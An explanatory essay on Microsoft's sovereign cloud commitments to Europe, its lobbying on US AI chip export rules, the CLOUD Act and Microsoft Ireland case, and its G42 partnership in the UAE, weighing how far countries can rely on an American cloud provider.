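# Microsoft's sovereign cloud commitments and its stance on AI diffusion abroad

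## Microsoft's cloud abroad and what it means for a country to control it

Microsoft is an American software company that also runs Azure, one of the world's largest cloud businesses. A cloud is computing, storage and software that a provider runs in its own datacentres and rents out over a network, so a hospital or tax office doesn't have to buy and maintain its own servers. Governments and firms get most of their AI this way. Since 2025 Microsoft has urged the US government to let American AI spread quickly to other countries, while promising those countries that they can safely depend on it, even during disputes with Washington. It sells a line of "sovereign cloud" products to back the promise. How far a country can rely on this promise depends on what it wants to be safe from, and people use "sovereignty" to mean several different things.

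### The layers of an AI service

When a doctor in a public hospital asks an AI assistant to summarise a patient's file, the request depends on several layers of technology, and the doctor gets no summary if any of them fails. The doctor types into an application, which passes the request to a model, the trained AI system that writes the summary. Cloud software beneath the model finds a free machine to run it, fetches the file from a database, checks that the doctor may see it and meters the time used. The machine stands in a datacentre, a building full of servers with heavy power and cooling equipment, and specialised chips inside the machine do the arithmetic.

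Microsoft is present in all five, though not equally. At the top, it sells applications such as Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant inside its office programs. It rents out access to its own models and those of other companies, notably OpenAI, in which it is a major shareholder. It develops most of its cloud software itself, and its services range from virtual machines (rented slices of a server) to databases and security monitoring. It operates datacentres in many countries. Microsoft (2025), which announced a set of commitments to Europe, described the datacentres there as infrastructure that can run national health systems and government services while data stays "close to home". Microsoft depends most on other companies for chips. It designs some for its own datacentres, but for Azure Local, the version of its cloud that runs on a customer's premises, it advertises support for the latest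 processors from Nvidia, another American company.

EU providers' share of the European cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has stagnated since, according to the explanatory memorandum to the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), a proposed EU law on cloud and AI supply. Three non-EU companies hold over 70%. *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act* (Propp, 2026) names them as Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Google. The market grew a great deal over those years, so European providers may well be selling more than they did in 2017, but a European ministry buying cloud services today will most likely buy them from an American company. The Commission wants to raise the European share to 30% by 2035, roughly its 2017 level, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission wants European providers of cloud services to double market share*.

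Part of the Commission's explanation is that the EU has too few datacentres, so European companies send important work through the infrastructure of the large foreign providers. The dependence extends beyond cloud. A separate communication on technological sovereignty (European Commission, 2026) cites an estimate from Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness that the EU relies on suppliers outside the bloc for over 80% of its digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property.

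### Three powers a foreign government may hold

A government can affect a company's customers abroad by giving orders to the company, if the company is within its jurisdiction. It can do this in three ways, which are easily confused. Suppose a health ministry outside the United States keeps its patient records, email and appointment system on Microsoft's cloud.

- **Withholding technology.** The ministry wants to add an AI system that reads X-rays, and the local datacentre needs newer chips for it. The US government refuses the export licence. Everything that ran yesterday still runs, but the X-ray reader never arrives. The instrument here is export controls, the US rules on which chips and other technology may go to which countries and buyers.
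- **Stopping a service.** After a diplomatic quarrel the US government puts the ministry under sanctions, and American firms may no longer serve it. On Monday morning the clinics open and the appointment system does not load.
- **Obtaining data.** An American prosecutor who is investigating a drug company for bribery gets a warrant for the mailbox of one of the ministry's purchasing officers. Microsoft hands over a copy. No service stops, and the ministry may not find out for a long time, if at all.

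The Commission's memorandum distinguishes foreign laws that mandate access to data from a further risk, that decisions by outsiders could disrupt a service. Propp, a former legal counsellor at the US mission to the EU, links the worry about data to the US CLOUD Act of 2018, and the worry about what European politicians call the "kill switch" to US sanctions law.

The distinction matters because a defence against one power can be useless against another. If the ministry encrypts its records and keeps the only key, a prosecutor who obtains them can't read them, but the appointment system still goes down. A complete spare copy of the system with a local company would keep the clinics open, but it wouldn't protect the mailbox that Microsoft still holds. Neither measure would help the ministry get the X-ray reader.

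### Four meanings of sovereignty

"Sovereign cloud" is a seller's label, and what the seller offers under it is some mixture of four properties.

Data residency means that the provider stores and processes the data within a given territory. Operational control is the power to decide who runs, maintains and has access to the systems. Legal immunity means that no foreign government can lawfully compel the service's operator. Independence of supply means that the customer can get every necessary layer from somewhere else, and so could keep the service running and renew it after a foreign supplier withdrew.

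The ministry can have residency without operational control, legal immunity or independence of supply. Suppose its contract keeps every patient record, backups included, on servers in the capital. The ministry can then truthfully tell parliament that no patient record has left the country. But it lacks operational control, because the provider's engineers in another country still install updates and can access the system to repair faults. It lacks legal immunity, because the provider's parent company is American and an American court can give it orders. It also lacks independence of supply, because only one company in the world can maintain the software, which runs on chips from another American company.

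A country can also have some of the other properties without the rest. Suppose the ministry hires a local firm, with local owners and staff, to run Microsoft's software in a local datacentre. The ministry then decides, through its contractor, who may enter the systems, and a US court would find it harder to reach the records. But the software still needs updates from Microsoft. If these stopped, the service would probably keep running for a while but become less secure each month, a gradual cut-off rather than a sudden one.

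### Microsoft's definition and a European one

Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, explained the company's view in an interview on the sidelines of a United Nations AI summit in Geneva in July 2026, published by Euronews as *‘AI sovereignty doesn’t mean doing it alone,’ says Microsoft's AI responsibility chief* (2026). *Microsoft’s AI Sovereignty Model Could Shape the Future of Government AI* (Allen, 2026) reports her argument that sovereignty is about control, not isolation. In her view, countries should adopt the world's best AI technology, adapt it to their own laws, languages, cultures and values, and keep control over how it is deployed, governed and used. She also worried that the digital divide between rich and poor countries could become a larger AI divide, and said that AI is much more valuable when it understands a local language than when it only translates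 from English.

This view has considerable merit, because few countries could build all five layers themselves. Cathy Li, who heads the World Economic Forum's centre for AI, made the same point to Euronews (2026) in January and said that sovereignty should therefore not mean isolation. For a small country whose language the leading models handle badly, a model that works in that language may matter more than the nationality of the datacentre's owner.

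Crampton's definition leaves out the supplier's own government. A ministry could have control in her sense, choosing its policies, tuning the model to its language and deciding which doctors may use it, while all three foreign powers remained unchanged. Other Microsoft executives come somewhat closer to the problem. In *One year on*, Abu-Ltaif and Bullwinkel (2026) write of customers retaining control over their data and critical operations. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, has said that nations want continuity of supply, according to a Politico report relayed by TechRound. His statement at least acknowledges the fear of a cut-off. Allen, who is sympathetic, calls Crampton's position clever for Microsoft because it lets the company tell governments that they can buy its global platform and stay sovereign.

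EuroStack, an industry initiative that campaigns for European technology, starts from the other end, with ownership. Under EuroStack's *A Proposed Framework for a “Buy European” Regulation of Strategic Digital Procurement* (2025), a supplier to the public sector would first face a pass/fail test. Its ultimate parent company must have its headquarters and legal seat in the EU or one of a few associated European countries, and be free of decisive outside control. Any bidder that fails is out, whatever it offers. Those that pass then collect points under four further headings:

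- technical: open standards and mostly open-source software, so that the customer can leave
- operational: datacentres, control systems and privileged staff all in Europe
- data: everything stored in the EU, and encrypted so that the provider itself cannot read it
- economic: most of the research and development behind the core technology done in Europe

This addresses much of what Crampton leaves out. EuroStack calls systems that keep data in Europe but depend entirely on closed foreign technology "sovereign prisons". The ministry is in that position if it has only data residency.

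The proposal has gaps of its own. None of its headings requires European chips, so a provider could pass the gate, score well, and still have to wait for an American export licence. It also barely addresses how much quality a customer gives up. In *By not controlling our critical digital infrastructure, we have ceded control*, an interview with the European computing research network HiPEAC, EuroStack's chair Cristina Caffarra asks what Europe's equivalent is to the full range, from chips to AI, that Amazon or Microsoft sells. She answers, "The truth is that we don't have one." Propp recounts that in 2023 France's data protection authority and courts concluded that only Microsoft had the capabilities to run the national Health Data Hub, which stores French residents' health data. France has since decided to move the hub to a French provider.

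European ownership does not guarantee legal immunity either. Propp notes that Canadian prosecutors ordered OVHcloud, a French company that would presumably meet EuroStack's criteria, to supply data for a criminal case. OVHcloud has also publicly acknowledged that it complies with the CLOUD Act and similar foreign laws. Doing business in a country gives that country's courts some power over a company, so domestic ownership probably reduces the exposure but cannot remove it for any provider that wants to do business abroad. EuroStack also has a commercial interest, because the European technology companies that lead it would win the contracts. Caffarra denies wanting autarky and speaks of European suppliers reaching 30 to 40% of their own market, which would leave most of it to foreign companies.

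The French and German governments published a definition in June 2026 that falls between the two. It describes digital sovereignty as the capacity to develop, provide, use, adapt and control digital technologies independently and securely, and to keep "final decision-making authority" over one's own processes. Germany's digital ministry (BMDS) released the text with *Deutschland und Frankreich präsentieren gemeinsame Definition von digitaler Souveränität* (2026). Its criteria include where the top holding company is based, as EuroStack's do, but it also allows providers from trusted partner states under certain conditions, and strength on one criterion can make up for weakness on another. An American supplier could in principle qualify, depending on whether the United States counts as a trusted partner. The paper is not binding and does not list the trusted partners.

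### The Microsoft Ireland case and the CLOUD Act

The power to obtain data has the best-documented history of the three, and Microsoft is central to it. In 2013 US federal agents got a warrant for the emails in an account that they suspected a Microsoft customer was using for drug trafficking. Microsoft found that the contents of the emails were all stored in its Dublin datacentre and refused to hand them over. The company argued, according to SCOTUSblog's summary, that US law does not apply overseas, so a US warrant could not reach a server in Ireland. Prosecutors answered that Microsoft's staff could retrieve the emails without leaving the United States.

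Microsoft lost at first, and the trial court held it in civil contempt. The federal appeals court in New York then reversed the decision. According to Justia's *United States v. Microsoft Corp* (2018), it held that Congress had not authorised warrants of this kind to operate abroad. The government took the case to the Supreme Court, but before the justices ruled, Congress passed the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act, or CLOUD Act, which President Trump signed on 23 March 2018. The act settled the point in the prosecutors' favour, and they obtained a new warrant under it. On 17 April the US Supreme Court (2018) declared the old dispute moot and vacated the lower courts' rulings, without deciding who had been right about the earlier law.

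EuroStack's paper describes a provider with a foreign parent as "legally incapable of resisting disclosure orders from its home government". The Irish case suggests this is a little too strong, since Microsoft resisted for more than four years and won on appeal. But the ruling held only until Congress changed the law, and no supplier can promise customers that the law won't change again.

The core rule is section 2713 of Title 18 of the United States Code. It covers providers of electronic communication and "remote computing" services, including email and cloud storage. Such a provider must "preserve, backup, or disclose" a customer's communications and records within its "possession, custody, or control", whether they are inside or outside the United States. Prosecutors still need the warrant or other legal process that the rest of the chapter requires, but the place of storage no longer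 matters. Data residency alone therefore doesn't protect a ministry from this law, because a court considers what the provider holds or controls. The section doesn't define "control", which leaves room for argument about a provider that stores encrypted files but has no key to them.

Other countries have this kind of reach too. Propp lists Belgium, Denmark, France, Spain and Ireland itself among the EU members that can compel companies to hand over evidence from abroad.

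Section 2713 only requires a provider to preserve, back up and disclose data. It gives the US government no power to shut down a service. US officials would need a different law, such as the one on sanctions, to shut down the ministry's appointment system.

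## The case for spreading American AI quickly, and the G42 partnership

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, made the company's case for exporting AI on 3 January 2025 in *The golden opportunity for American AI* (2025), a post on Microsoft's blog. The new Congress met that day and Donald Trump's second term was two weeks away, as GeekWire noted. Smith was writing for the people who would soon set the rules on selling AI chips abroad. His argument has four premises:

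- AI is a general-purpose technology, one that raises productivity across the whole economy, as electricity did.
- Technology markets may have network effects, meaning that a product gains value as more people use it. The race to supply other countries will therefore probably go to "the fastest first mover".
- China is preparing to do with AI what it did with telecoms equipment, using subsidised chips and datacentres in developing countries.
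- American companies and investors can outspend the Chinese state.

Smith concluded that export controls should keep advanced chips in trusted, well-protected datacentres and otherwise let American companies expand quickly, so that friendly countries have a reliable supply. He didn't want the US government to match Chinese subsidies, though he thought development banks and foreign aid might have a role in some poorer countries.

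### How firmly a country is tied to its first AI platform

The comparison with electricity gives countries a reason to want AI, but not American AI in particular. In *Winning the AI Race*, his Senate testimony of 8 May, Smith (2025) argued that the countries that gain most from such a technology are often those that use it most widely, not necessarily those that invented it. On this view Kenya should adopt AI quickly, but French or Chinese AI might meet its needs. Smith also said that over 700 million people still have no electricity at home, almost 150 years after Edison's light bulb. If AI spreads anything like that slowly, late suppliers have plenty of time. The case for spreading American AI quickly therefore depends on the network effects.

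Smith wrote in January that a country which standardises on China's AI platform will probably keep relying on it. How likely this is depends on the layer of the platform. Models are fairly easy to swap, because an application's developers can point it at another model and test whether the results are still good enough. Microsoft's own business relies on this. In the United Arab Emirates it offers models from OpenAI, Anthropic and open-source developers alongside its own, and Smith's testimony listed China's DeepSeek among the companies that supply models.

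The cloud that a model runs on is much harder to leave than the model. A hospital may have ten years of records and every nurse's access rights in one provider's system, and technicians who know only that provider's tools. It would have to redo most of this to switch. Smith's prediction is therefore fairly convincing for clouds and datacentres but weak for models.

Chinese models have meanwhile spread in the United States. Many are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the trained model and run it on their own machines. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, November 2026) describes a report in which the Republican chairs of two House committees found that American startups and large companies are adopting these models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. Their examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker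 of the coding tool Cursor. No export rule keeps American AI from these companies, and they had access to it before the Chinese models arrived, so price and openness apparently mattered more to them than which models came first.

The chairs give Smith some support. They call the companies' move towards Chinese models a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years, which suggests that even models can become hard to replace. But this warning is a forecast, while the move has already happened.

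Microsoft can reasonably reply that a company running a downloaded Chinese model on an American cloud still pays for American datacentres and chips, and that Beijing can't switch off a copy it doesn't host. The model might still contain hidden flaws or give slanted answers. The reply also defends a narrower claim than the original, because American clouds could spread while American models lose market share. That would be bad for Anthropic, but Microsoft would still be paid for its cloud services, even if its stake in OpenAI lost value.

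Making this argument to Washington while selling to foreign governments is also awkward for Microsoft, because European ministries fear the dependence that makes an early lead so valuable to the United States.

### The Huawei comparison and American capital

Smith's historical evidence comes from telecoms. Western companies such as Lucent, Alcatel, Ericsson and Nokia built the early products and defined the international standards. Huawei then invested in innovation, and the Chinese government subsidised its sales, especially in developing countries. Huawei's equipment became the backbone of many national networks, and by 2020 the first Trump administration was treating its 5G equipment as a security problem. Smith saw early signs of a repeat in AI, though he named no recipient country or project. He said China was offering developing countries subsidised access to scarce chips and promising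 to build local datacentres.

The Huawei story shows that subsidies work and that installed equipment is hard to remove. It is weak evidence for moving first, because the Western companies moved first and lost. Smith could answer that each country is a separate race, and that in many of them Huawei was the first to build a modern network on a large scale. That is plausible, but if so, cheap finance probably matters more than quick export licences.

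Chinese AI companies also have trouble getting enough advanced chips, partly because of US controls, whereas Huawei had no comparable shortage of parts while it was winning those markets. Any chip that China sends to Africa is one that its own developers can't use. US policy partly determines how long the shortage lasts. In January 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, loosened its policy on some chip sales to China. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials review applications for these sales case by case instead of presuming refusal. The more chips China gets, the more its AI companies' position will resemble Huawei's.

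Smith wrote that Microsoft was on track to spend about $80 billion on AI datacentres in fiscal 2025, more than half of it in the United States. The company had also announced plans to invest over $35 billion in 14 countries within three years. With the investment firm BlackRock and MGX, an Emirati state-backed investor, it was setting up a fund that would add as much as $100 billion.

These very large sums may not go where China is competing. Private investors build where customers can pay, whereas Smith expected Chinese subsidies in "places like Africa, Asia, and Latin America". Some of the capital isn't American, since MGX's money comes from Abu Dhabi. Microsoft's best reply is that its infrastructure already reaches 40 countries, including some in the Global South, and that a datacentre with paying customers should outlast one that needs a subsidy every year.

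### The AI Diffusion Rule and Smith's campaign against it

Twelve days after Smith's post, in the last week of the Biden administration, Commerce published the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted the world into three tiers. Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, an investment newsletter, describes a small group of close allies with unrestricted access and a middle group of more than 120 countries under caps on computing power. The rule cut off rivals such as China and Russia completely, according to GZERO Media. It also limited how much of their own capacity American cloud companies could place outside the top tier, and put controls on the weights of some closed AI models.

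Smith replied on 27 February in *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep in the AI global race*. He wanted to drop the caps but keep what he called the qualitative provisions, under which chips go only to certified, secure datacentres whose operators must guard against diversion to China and use by adversaries. His list of "American friends" in Tier Two included Switzerland, Poland, Greece, Singapore, India, Indonesia, Israel, the UAE and Saudi Arabia. He wrote that customers there now worried about being unable to buy enough AI capacity, and that they would look elsewhere, which meant China. He repeated the argument to the Senate in May.

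The worry about confidence is reasonable, because a Polish bank choosing a cloud for the next decade has to care about a cap even if it doesn't limit supply yet. Smith was in effect complaining on his customers' behalf about the power to withhold technology, one of the three powers a supplier's government holds. His claim that these customers would turn to China is weaker. He gave no example of a customer that had done so, and by his own account Chinese chips were scarce.

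The security case for stricter controls starts from how Chinese companies get round the existing ones. Smugglers can ship chips to China through a third country. A Chinese company can also rent time on chips in a datacentre abroad, such as in Malaysia, without the hardware entering China. BIS (2026) gave this remote access as the reason for its latest rule. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that House Democrats want records on how officials handled a chip-diversion investigation in Singapore involving Nvidia.

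Security standards only help if the checks work, whereas a cap limits how much can leak even when they fail. Smith never really addressed this advantage, though he did ask for more resources for Commerce to enforce the standards. Microsoft can also argue that inspectors can watch one large datacentre that it manages more easily than hundreds of small buyers. This is a good argument for trusting Microsoft's own sites, but a weaker one for trusting anyone else's.

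Smith openly acknowledged the company's interest, writing that Microsoft's ability to keep growing and investing at its current pace "depends in important part on exporting our technology services". The standards he wanted to keep cost Microsoft money, which counts in his favour, but they cost a smaller rival proportionately more. Dropping the caps and keeping the standards is about the best combination for a company of Microsoft's size.

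He replies that the country gains along with the company. When Microsoft spends $700 million on datacentres in Poland, workers in Indiana build the generators. The interests of Microsoft and the United States diverge when chips leak, because Microsoft has already earned its revenue and the United States bears the harm to its security.

### US policy since May 2025

On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the rule's requirements would have applied, BIS announced that it would not enforce them. It promised to formally repeal and replace the rule, which took eighteen months. *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026) describes the confusion during that time. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive for Congress, decided that the announcement was a rule, which BIS had to submit to Congress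 before it could formally take effect. Meanwhile, BIS had to clarify that companies headquartered in China still needed licences for advanced chips, even at their sites outside China.

The replacement took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists several changes that matter here:

- BIS formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the controls on model weights.
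- Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk of diversion. Sales to companies with US headquarters are exempt, provided the exporter reports them.
- Exporters anywhere need a licence if they know that the chips will go into a datacentre that provides significant computing power to Chinese companies. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or roughly 2,400 of Nvidia's A100 chips.

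Smith got only part of what he had asked for. The caps are gone, but according to Gayed, BIS also removed the Data Center Validated End User programme, which authorised datacentre operators under the old rule. That took away part of the security framework, although the new control on remote access does serve Smith's aim of keeping adversaries from using the chips. Singapore and Indonesia, both on his list of friends, are under licence requirements again, and this time the rule treats American companies better than local ones. Microsoft can fill a datacentre in Jakarta with Nvidia chips with only an exporter's report, while an Indonesian company has to wait for a licence. If Indonesia wants a local operator in charge of its AI, getting the hardware is now harder than renting from an American operator. The exemption makes sense as a precaution against smuggling, and it also gives Microsoft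 a commercial advantage.

### G42

G42 is an AI company in Abu Dhabi that Microsoft calls the UAE's "sovereign AI company". In 2024, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company and Smith joined its board, according to Semafor's *Microsoft expands in UAE with $15.2B in investment* (2025).

American officials had distrusted G42 because of its business with China, including its use of Huawei equipment. In December 2023 its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. The newspaper reported in February 2024 that G42's technology fund had since sold its Chinese holdings, including a stake in ByteDance, the parent company of TikTok. Much of the public evidence for this break comes from G42 itself. Microsoft published a long account of the partnership in November 2025 that omitted G42's history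 with China.

The investment came with an "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement" that, despite its name, is between the two companies. They drafted it in close consultation with both governments and took suggestions from members of Congress. It requires them to meet or exceed US standards on cybersecurity and physical security, export controls, data protection, responsible AI and checks on who their customers are. Smith prefers this kind of control, which sets conditions on conduct but no cap. Microsoft says it has built a strong compliance system based on auditing standards, but its account gives no audit results.

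Microsoft plans to invest $15.2 billion in the UAE between 2023 and 2029. It expected to have spent just over $7.3 billion by the end of 2025, including the stake in G42 and more than $4.6 billion on datacentres. It planned to spend the remaining $7.9 billion after that, including more than $5.5 billion on infrastructure.

Microsoft needed American licences for the chips. Those from the Biden administration let it build up the equivalent of 21,500 A100s in the UAE. In September 2025 the Trump administration licensed the equivalent of 60,400 more, in the form of Nvidia's much newer GB300s, bringing the total to 81,900, nearly four times the earlier stock. Fortune (2025) reported the second batch as more than 60,000 chips, but Microsoft's figure measures computing power. A GB300 has the computing power of many A100s, so the number of physical chips must be far smaller.

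All these chips were for Microsoft's datacentres. The company described the approval as a "first step" towards access for the Emiratis themselves, according to Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval ‘first step’ for Emirati access*. Access widened on 10 July 2026, when the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) allowed UAE government agencies, G42, its subsidiary Core42 and eight American companies, including Microsoft, to receive AI chips in the country without a licence. Other Emirati companies still need a licence or have to apply for approval. The UAE reaffirmed a promise to make matching investments in American AI infrastructure, according to BIS's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026).

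G42's permission expires on 6 April 2027, while Microsoft's has no expiry date. If G42 and Core42 have not become "U.S. companies" by then, they must apply to stay on the list. The notice doesn't explain what becoming a US company involves. G42 was considering selling some shares to American investors, according to a Wall Street Journal story relayed in Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026).

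Oddly, a sovereign AI company has to consider becoming American to secure its chips. The change would also sacrifice some sovereignty, because US courts and sanctions officials could give orders to an American G42 much more easily. The UAE would become less exposed to the US withholding technology but more exposed to US court orders and sanctions.

Other critics object that the terms are too generous. Senator Elizabeth Warren called for the commerce secretary to testify about the national security risks (ChinaTechNews, 2026, *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX*). The Commerce Department had also promised to look favourably on applications involving MGX, Microsoft's fund partner. MGX had used a cryptocurrency linked to the Trump family for a $2 billion investment. *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* (Mattone, 2026) reports a worry that G42 could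 rent its computing power to Beijing. Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, called some of the commentary inaccurate, and his company argued that the decision would strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*).

The November rule on remote access partly addresses the worry about renting. It applies to G42 despite the company's place on the July list, because being listed doesn't override controls on how a buyer uses the chips. The rule's threshold is about 3% of the computing power that Microsoft had licences for in the UAE, so a large rental to a Chinese company would easily exceed it. But the requirement depends on what the seller knows, and someone still has to find out who the customers are.

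The partnership was also supposed to bring American AI to poorer countries. In a January 2025 post, Smith named Kenya, where the two companies had announced a $1 billion package in May 2024 that included a datacentre running on geothermal power. In its November 2025 account, Microsoft mentions research on languages spoken in Kenya but not the datacentre. This is weak support for the claim that private capital will beat Chinese subsidies in Africa, though it doesn't prove that the project failed.

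G42 has meanwhile become an exporter too. It signed an agreement to deploy a supercomputer in India with chips from the American company Cerebras, according to Ghosh (2026), in *India-UAE pact challenges dominance of American tech giants*. The deal would spread American chips, but it would also give an Emirati company business that Microsoft might have wanted.

Smith can fairly count the UAE as a success. By Microsoft's estimate, 59.4% of the population was using generative AI in late 2025, the highest share in the world, and G42, a company with Chinese ties, had moved to the American side. But AI use reached that level while Microsoft still needed licences for its chips, so licensing evidently didn't stop AI from spreading. G42 also gave up its Chinese suppliers at a time when Washington could refuse it American chips. If the chips had been freely available, G42 would have had less reason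 to choose between American and Chinese suppliers. Microsoft could answer that G42 switched because it expected chips in return, and that a permanent cap would have offered it nothing. Both points are probably right, since conditions give Washington leverage only if buyers believe that meeting them will get them the chips.

Few countries could get the same terms. BIS explained the July rule by citing the UAE's military partnership with the United States, its help against Iran and its investments of over $1 trillion in the American economy, and Kenya has nothing on that scale to offer.

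## The European commitments of April 2025 and the risk of a cut-off

Smith had asked Washington not to withhold technology from friendly countries. On 30 April 2025 he was in Brussels, where customers had another fear, that an American order might stop services they already used. Microsoft announced five commitments to Europe that day. It promised to:

- build more AI and cloud capacity there
- keep its services running through political disputes, which it calls digital resilience
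- protect the privacy of European data
- help defend Europe against cyberattacks
- support European competitiveness, including open-source software

Under the first commitment, Microsoft planned to raise its European datacentre capacity by 40% in two years and to have more than 200 datacentres across the continent. Capacity would more than double between 2023 and 2027. Foley (2025) pointed out in *Microsoft: European customers can count on us* that Smith gave no costs or list of countries, and that the company had recently been slowing datacentre construction worldwide. By April 2026, Microsoft had opened new cloud regions in Austria, Denmark and Belgium, according to the progress report by Abu-Ltaif and Bullwinkel.

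More datacentres offer little protection against a cut-off, because Microsoft owns them and would receive the order to suspend service. The company correctly says that its investments "aren't on wheels", so a European government could seize a building. But it would still need people who could run the software inside.

### The resilience commitment and what Microsoft has carried out

The second commitment deals directly with a cut-off. It has four parts:

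- **A European board.** A board made up only of European nationals oversees the European datacentres under European law. It took effect on 26 June 2025. Its members are employees of the Irish subsidiary that owns the company's European datacentre entities, according to an overview by Microsoft.
- **The Digital Resilience Commitment.** Microsoft must contest any government order to suspend its European cloud operations. It added this duty to its standard data protection contract in September 2025.
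- **Back-up code in Switzerland.** Microsoft said it would keep copies of its code in a secure repository there and give European partners the legal right to use them if needed. In February 2026 Microsoft (2026) still described the store to Swiss customers in the future tense, and the April progress report doesn't mention it.
- **Continuity partners.** European companies would keep services going if Microsoft had to suspend them. In November 2025 Microsoft signed an agreement with Delos Cloud, a subsidiary of the German software company SAP that offers Microsoft's software to the German public sector.

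So the board and the contract clause exist, the partnership exists on paper, and the code store may not exist yet. Microsoft also promised to hire an independent auditor to verify its commitments to Europe. Abu-Ltaif and Bullwinkel don't mention an audit, and most of the evidence of progress comes from Microsoft.

The board probably makes a cut-off somewhat harder. Managers in the United States could not easily close European datacentres without the European directors noticing, and those directors have duties under European law. But the directors work for a subsidiary, and its American parent can presumably replace them. The parent also supplies the software updates, and a board for datacentre operations has little power over those.

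### What the promise requires

Microsoft's central commitment is to "promptly and vigorously contest" an order to suspend or cease cloud operations in Europe, using all legal avenues available. If Microsoft sues, loses and switches the service off, it has kept its promise. The customer would have a claim for breach of contract only if Microsoft had not contested the order.

An American company probably couldn't offer more, since a promise to disobey American law would not be credible and managers who kept it might be prosecuted. The duty to sue still has some value, because a US official considering a cut-off now has to expect a public lawsuit from one of the country's largest companies, and Microsoft can't drop the case in return for a favour without breaching its contracts with governments across Europe. Microsoft has also sued the US government before. It cites four lawsuits against the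 executive branch under President Obama and a successful Supreme Court case during Trump's first term over the rights of immigrant employees.

Those cases didn't threaten the rest of Microsoft's business much. A fight over sanctions on a European government might, because Microsoft sells to the US government and needs its licences to send AI chips to many countries. The contract obliges Microsoft to litigate, but Microsoft could deliberately make a weak case, and a customer would find that difficult to prove.

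US sanctions usually take effect without an order to a supplier. The Treasury puts a person or organisation on a list, after which Americans may not do business with them. A promise to contest "orders" could fail to cover sanctions at all. Microsoft's lawyers seem to have noticed this gap, because the title of the contract appendix refers to an "Order or Binding Legal Obligation" suspending online services.

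Another part of the contract may conflict with this commitment. The September 2022 version of the same document allowed Microsoft to "modify or terminate" a product because of government requirements (Microsoft, 2022). A ministry's lawyers should check whether its current contract has a similar clause and, if so, which of the two prevails.

### Who is left out

In April 2025 Microsoft promised to put the commitment into its contracts with European national governments and the European Commission. The September appendix has a longer list, which according to Microsoft covers the Commission and national, federal and regional governments in the EU, countries preparing to join it, the European Free Trade Association, the United Kingdom, Monaco and the Vatican. These customers get the commitment automatically.

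The list doesn't name private companies, municipalities, international organisations or any EU institution except the Commission. The promise covers a health ministry but not a private hospital. It probably doesn't cover a city-run hospital either, though that may depend on the country's legal structure.

The limit to listed governments hardly matters if an order covers all of Microsoft's European operations, because Microsoft would fight it on those governments' behalf and everyone else would benefit if it won. But if Washington sanctioned a single bank, port operator or court, that organization could not hold Microsoft to a duty to sue. Such narrow orders are also more likely, because closing the whole European cloud would do enormous damage to Microsoft and other American firms in Europe.

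According to the Atlantic Council, which hosted the Brussels event, Smith said there that an order to suspend Microsoft's European operations was "exceedingly unlikely". He said US officials he had recently met seemed surprised that Europeans worried about it. He was probably right about a general shutdown, but a single organisation that has angered the White House has little reason to be reassured by his estimate.

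### Whether a court would act before the service stopped

An American judge can suspend a government measure within days while the case continues. In September 2020 a federal judge in San Francisco blocked the first Trump administration's ban on the Chinese app WeChat just before it was due to take effect. The ruling relied heavily on the free-speech rights of WeChat's users in the United States. A ministry in Madrid has no such rights under the American constitution, and American judges tend to defer to the president on foreign policy and national security. Microsoft says it is confident of its legal rights to keep the datacentres operating, but doesn't specify those rights.

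Delay would also favour the government in a sanctions case, whereas in the Irish email case it favoured Microsoft, which could withhold the emails while the courts heard the dispute. A sanctions prohibition applies immediately, so a supplier that continues its service while waiting for a ruling is breaking the law unless a judge suspends the measure. Winning a lawsuit after six months would be far too late for a hospital that had lost its appointment system.

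Foley raised a different objection, that the promise only works while the US government respects its courts. She wrote that the Trump administration had shown signs of believing it was free to ignore rulings, and that Smith didn't address this. The objection is less serious here than in many other areas because Microsoft runs the service. If a court suspended an order to cut off service, Microsoft could lawfully continue, and officials couldn't shut the service off themselves. They could still retaliate against the company, for example by holding up its export licences.

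### Whether partners could take over

To run a cloud from a back-up copy of its code, a partner would have to build the code into working software, load it onto thousands of servers, restore the customers' data and access rights, and repair whatever breaks. Most of the experts in this work are Microsoft's own engineers. Delos shows that a separate company can run Microsoft's software with local staff. But heise online's *SAP*, written before Delos opened, describes Microsoft as the source of Delos's updates, so even Delos's software would start to become outdated if Microsoft had to stop supplying them.

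The November 2025 agreement helps Delos's existing government clients much more than it helps other European customers. SAP said it would keep services running for those clients in emergencies such as sanctions, according to Bloomberg's *SAP to Keep Microsoft EU Cloud Running If Trump Orders Shutdown* (2025). They already use Delos, so they would not have to migrate. Other public bodies and highly regulated companies in Europe get an option to move to Delos, which Microsoft's overview says applies if a non-European government legally restricts Microsoft from serving them and it "ceases to do so as a result". They would therefore start migrating when their old systems had already been shut off or were about to be.

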